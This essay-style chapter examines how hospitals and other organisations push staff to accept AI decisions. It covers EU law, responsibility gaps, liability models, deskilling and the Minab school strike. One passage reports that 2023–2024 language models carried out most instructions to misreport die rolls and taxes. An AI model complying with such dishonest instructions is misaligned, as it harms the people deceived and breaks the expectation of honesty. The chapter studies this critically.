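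Of the five cases, the honest track record is plainly lawful, and the slider and the staged successes would be hard to bring under the ban unless they misled someone and led to an injury. The selective explanation and the anxious message are more likely to fall under it in a hospital. Article 5(1)(b), which bans exploiting vulnerabilities, would seldom help the anxious nurse, because it covers only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The Commission notes that Article 5(1)(a) can cover other vulnerabilities. If the system inferred her anxiety from biometric data, such as her face or voice, it would fall under a separate ban on emotion recognition at work. That ban does not require harm, but it has exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

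A company that breaks any of these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far its public bodies, including public hospitals, can be fined. Because these fines are the Act's heaviest, the Commission wants authorities to read the bans narrowly. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) describes two additions to Article 5 that took effect on 2 December 2026, but they concern sexual imagery made without consent and child abuse material, not persuasion.

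Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the national authority. But a nurse can hardly complain about an influence she hasn't noticed, so enforcement depends largely on inspections that authorities start themselves. These have only just begun, and Denmark's digital agency announced the end of its first round in September 2026 (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). To find out whether a triage screen manipulates nurses, an inspector would need the explanations that nurses saw and the supplier's records of what the screen was trained to achieve.

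## Who answers for a decision that has been handed over

Suppose a hospital has spent the past year persuading its nurses to accept more of the triage machine's levels. The machine assigns a feverish infant level 4, the nurse enters level 4, and the infant goes into shock in the waiting room. Several people are answerable for this, but in different senses.

Causal responsibility means having contributed to the outcome. The nurse, the manager who ran the campaign, the engineers who trained the machine on too few infants, and the machine itself all contributed. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise. Philosophers usually require that a person had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. By that standard, the machine is not morally responsible, and the nurse may not be either. Legal responsibility means having to pay compensation or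 face punishment. Someone can be legally responsible without deserving blame, since many legal systems make employers pay for their employees' negligence even if the employers did nothing wrong.

### Too little blame, or blame in the wrong place

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that keep learning in use create a responsibility gap. Their makers can't predict their behavior and their operators can't control it, so neither meets the usual conditions for blame when the machine does harm. If the triage machine had retrained itself on last month's patients and begun to underrate fevers, then on this argument nobody could fairly be blamed for what happened to the infant.

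The argument doesn't apply to a fixed formula, which treats infants the same way in the hospital as it did in testing. Even when a machine keeps learning, someone chose to use it where an unexpected error could kill a patient. That person may not deserve blame for the particular error but can deserve it for taking the risk or failing to monitor the machine. A gap in responsibility remains when everyone took reasonable care and a patient still died. Surgery has the same gap, and some countries deal with it by compensating patients without requiring proof that anyone was at fault.

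In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different failure, the moral crumple zone, in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft. Many accounts blamed the pilots, although years of automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

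A triage nurse can easily end up in the pilots' position, because her name is on the record beside the triage level. The record looks the same whether she examined the infant and agreed with the machine or accepted its level without checking while ten people waited.

### Persuaded to accept, then blamed for accepting

The hospital told the nurse she overrode the machine too often. After the infant's collapse, it tells her she should have used her judgement. Either complaint might be fair by itself, but together they leave her no safe way to act, since she can't know beforehand which levels the hospital will later say she should have questioned.

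Blame also affects what she does with the next patient. Let *c* again be the chance that the machine is right when she disagrees with it on a yes-or-no question. If she accepts a wrong answer, she faces blame of size A. If she overrides a right one, she faces blame of size B. Accepting is safer for her if

(1 − c)A < cB, which means c > A / (A + B)

If the hospital treats wrong overrides and wrong acceptances equally severely, the threshold is 50%, and she protects herself best by choosing the answer more likely to be right. If it treats wrong overrides four times as severely, accepting is safer for her whenever the machine has more than a 20% chance of being right. If it treats wrong acceptances four times as severely, accepting is safer only when that chance is above 80%. Under either unequal rule, she will sometimes protect herself best by entering a level she thinks is probably wrong.

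In *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a review for the French data protection authority, Barot (2024) explains that if people attribute responsibility for a decision to the algorithm, the human has more to lose by departing from its advice and is therefore encouraged to accept it. A hospital can therefore raise acceptance without changing what the screen shows, by investigating every case where overriding the algorithm caused harm and none where accepting its advice did.

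How much blame the nurse deserves depends partly on how the hospital persuaded her. If it gave her an honest record showing that the machine did badly on infants, she had good reason to doubt the level 4, and much of the responsibility is hers. If the record combined infants with adults, she relied on it reasonably, and the people who compiled it bear more responsibility. If the hospital manipulated her, it bypassed the judgement it now accuses her of failing to use. She still shares the blame, as the hospital may point out, because a nurse has a duty to each patient that no employer can cancel. But her share doesn't reduce anyone else's, because blame isn't a fixed sum.

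### Liability as a method of persuasion

Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, models an online clinic that uses liability to influence how far its doctors rely on AI. The clinic decides what share of the cost of a diagnostic error its doctors must bear. Each doctor then either confirms the AI's diagnosis or makes an independent one. Confirming takes 5 minutes and gives the right diagnosis 90% of the time. An independent diagnosis takes 10 minutes and is right 95% of the time, but requires extra effort from the doctor, valued at $60. Each error costs $2,000.

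If the doctor bears a share θ of that cost, confirming adds an expected liability of

θ × 2,000 × 0.05 = 100θ

and saves $60 of effort. Doctors therefore confirm the AI's answer when their share is below 60% and diagnose independently when it is above. If an error cost $4,000, the switch would come at 30%.

In the model, the clinic's cheapest policy is to give doctors 40% of the liability. All the doctors then accept every AI diagnosis, and the clinic needs five doctors instead of nine. The clinic has persuaded them without mentioning the AI's accuracy, which is lower than theirs.

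With 50 patients an hour, this policy causes 2.5 more errors an hour than independent diagnosis would, at a total cost of $5,000. Xiao's formulas put the savings in wages and waiting time at only about $2,400 an hour. The clinic still prefers the policy, partly because the doctors pay for some of the errors and partly because raising their share to 60% would cost about $8,100 an hour for nine doctors in legal, administrative and retention costs. If the model is right about those costs, a rule requiring independent diagnosis would protect patients more cheaply than a contract that raises the doctors' share until they choose to do it.

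Xiao chose these figures to illustrate the model and did not measure how real doctors respond. The model also assumes that the doctor is more accurate than the AI. Where the machine is more accurate, as GPT-4 was in the experiment by Goh and colleagues, confirming its diagnosis is easier and safer, so the model's doctors would not diagnose for themselves however much of the liability they bore. Real doctors might still do so if they expected a court to judge an error more harshly when they had followed a machine, whereas in the model an error costs a doctor the same either way.

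### What European law requires

Two European laws limit how far an organisation can go to get people to accept machine decisions. Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias. The Act lists the triage of emergency patients as a high-risk use.

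Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year and postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

Knowing about automation bias may do little to prevent it. Barot describes an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians chose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients. Clinicians did about as well with a machine's recommendations as without them, and worse than the machine alone. When the recommendation was wrong, they did worse than clinicians who had not seen one. The monitors in Sele and Chugunova's experiment also missed many of the largest errors, although they were free to change every estimate. A hospital could therefore warn its nurses about bias, give them a working override button, and still have poor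 oversight. If its managers also pressure the nurses to use the button less, they undermine a separate duty in Article 26, which requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article allows exceptions for consent, for contracts that need such processing, and for cases authorised by law, but these exceptions are narrower for decisions based on health data.

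Article 22 can apply even when a person approves each decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored how likely people were to repay a loan, and bank employees decided whether to lend. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. On Barot's reading, the employees' involvement was not meaningful because they systematically followed the score. The ruling placed responsibility on the agency as well as the bank.

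A successful persuasion campaign could therefore change how the law classifies a decision. If nurses accept 99% of the machine's levels, a patient's lawyer can argue that the machine decides and the nurse only enters the result. The Court set no percentage, and the hospital could use a sample of levels that nurses chose before seeing the machine's to show that the two usually match. Requiring nurses to override a quota of levels would make the acceptance rate look better but harm patients.

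### What delegation does to the person who delegates

Handing over a decision can change what people are willing to ask for. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a standard test of honesty. Participants see a die roll in private, report the number and receive that many cents, so they can earn more by lying. In the first experiment, 597 people were each responsible for ten reports. Some reported the numbers themselves, and the others had a machine report for them.

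| How people made the reports | Share who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of examples to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment with 801 people, those in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first experiment. Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions let people profit from a lie without spelling it out. The dial's settings may also explain part of the gap. Only one of the seven put accuracy entirely first, so someone who picked at random would have looked honest about 14% of the time.

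When people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a die task, about a quarter of the instructions requested some cheating, whether they were meant for a machine or another person. Across this task and a similar one about declaring income for tax, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models from 2023 and 2024 carried out about 95% of such instructions in the die task and 60% in the tax task. An explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's instructions, reduced the models' compliance more than general reminders about honesty did.

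A manager who tells a supplier to tune the triage machine for shorter waits is much like somebody setting the dial. The machine might meet the target by rating sick patients as less urgent than they are. The manager would probably never order a nurse to do that, and some nurses would refuse. If the hospital has persuaded its nurses to accept whatever rating the machine gives, it has also removed their chance to refuse.

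People who delegate may also get worse at the work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. It compares only examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

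A drop of 6 percentage points in so short a time is worrying, but the study can't prove that the AI caused it. It compared two periods, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed between them. It also ended too soon to show whether the loss would continue or whether doctors could recover.

Skill loss makes a handover harder to reverse. Suppose nurses make the right decision for 80% of patients and a new machine does so for 85%. After two years of accepting the machine's decisions, the nurses get only 70% right unaided. The mix of patients then changes, and the machine drops to 75%. The hospital still has reason to keep the machine, because it is more accurate than the nurses are now, even though it is less accurate than they were two years earlier.

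If the hospital switched the machine off and the nurses regained their skill at a steady pace over six months, patients would get worse decisions for the first three months and better ones from then on. The gains would make up for the losses only after six months. Nurses who joined after the handover may have no earlier skill to regain and would take longer.

The hospital can make a return easier by having nurses enter their own level first for some patients, which gives them practice and measures how much they rely on the machine. It can also run occasional shifts without the machine to find out whether the department could cope.

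### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the Iranian city of Minab. It killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), though other counts differ slightly. The attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps plan strikes.

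There is still no official public account of what went wrong. US lawmakers demanded the Pentagon's findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November. The public must rely on press reports, most of which cite unnamed officials.

In September, IBTimes UK's *Overreliance on Palantir AI System Contributed to US Strike* (2026) reported that officials involved in the investigation believed outdated intelligence, rushed targeting and excessive reliance on Maven had contributed to the strike. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) also listed cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm as a factor. Other reports mention ignored warnings, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes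 a missed note saying the site was a school. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

An earlier account, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), blames people. Its sources thought the site had probably come from a target list that US analysts had built up over decades. Analysts had missed public information about the school, as well as new walls and a separate entrance visible in satellite images. Albergotti thought AI would have been unlikely to make that error, and that a closer look at the images or an internet search could have prevented the strike.

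The two accounts could both be true. Analysts could have left an old entry in the database, Maven could have turned it into a recommendation, and reviewers could have accepted the recommendation without checking the entry. In that case the software would have worked as its makers intended, but people would still have relied on it too much. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review such material. Barot notes that this kind of time pressure also pushes people towards the machine's suggestion.

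To settle the matter, the Pentagon would have to disclose whether Maven suggested the site or only displayed it, what the reviewers saw and how long they had. It may not have all of these records. When journalists asked about a different strike, a US military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

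David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a human made the final decision in Minab. If he is right, that person is the most likely to become the moral crumple zone, but his account doesn't show how much control they had. Blaming Maven alone would also spare whoever set the pace of the strikes and cut the staff. Legal responsibility can be assessed before the software's role is settled. A United Nations fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed war crimes, and The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* lists the school among the cases. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would require.

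### What the scientists owe

Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, and so don't get them. Behavioural and data scientists face a similar problem when a client asks only for higher acceptance. Their professional codes require them to consider more than the client's request. Under the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computing professionals, members must put the public good above all else and report risks of harm. The American Psychological Association requires psychologists to say so when an employer's demands conflict with its code, and to try to resolve the conflict.

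The scientists need to measure how cases turn out when the machine and the staff disagree, how much time staff have for each decision, and how well staff decide unaided. If the client refuses to pay for all of this, the scientists should insist on a small sample of answers that staff give before seeing the machine's, matched to outcomes.

Before the work starts, the scientists should give the client a written statement of where accepting the machine's advice more often would do harm. They should tell staff what method they are using on them and where the machine is weak. They should also keep a log of what each person saw, which version of the system produced it and what target they trained it to meet. After the infant's collapse, that log could show that the nurse saw a confident level 4 and no warning about infants, and investigators would then have to look beyond her.

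Scientists should turn down a contract that ties their pay to the acceptance rate. They should also refuse to hide the machine's errors from staff, to use a method that works only if staff don't know about it, or to continue when the client won't let outcomes be measured. They can refuse to run a campaign at a hospital that disciplines nurses for overriding the machine and lets them take the blame when they accept its mistakes.

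A scientist may argue for staying on a project because somebody less careful would take the job. Staying can be the better choice if the scientist has real power to change the design or stop the campaign. Without it, the scientist mostly adds credibility to the project.

Members of a mixed team may be tempted to shift responsibility to each other. The behavioural scientist can say that accuracy was the data scientist's job, and the data scientist can say that somebody else decided how to influence the nurses. Each would be describing their own task correctly, but nobody would have checked whether the nurses were right to accept the machine's advice more often. The team can prevent this by requiring both scientists to approve every change meant to raise acceptance, after looking at the same table of outcomes, and by letting either of them halt it.
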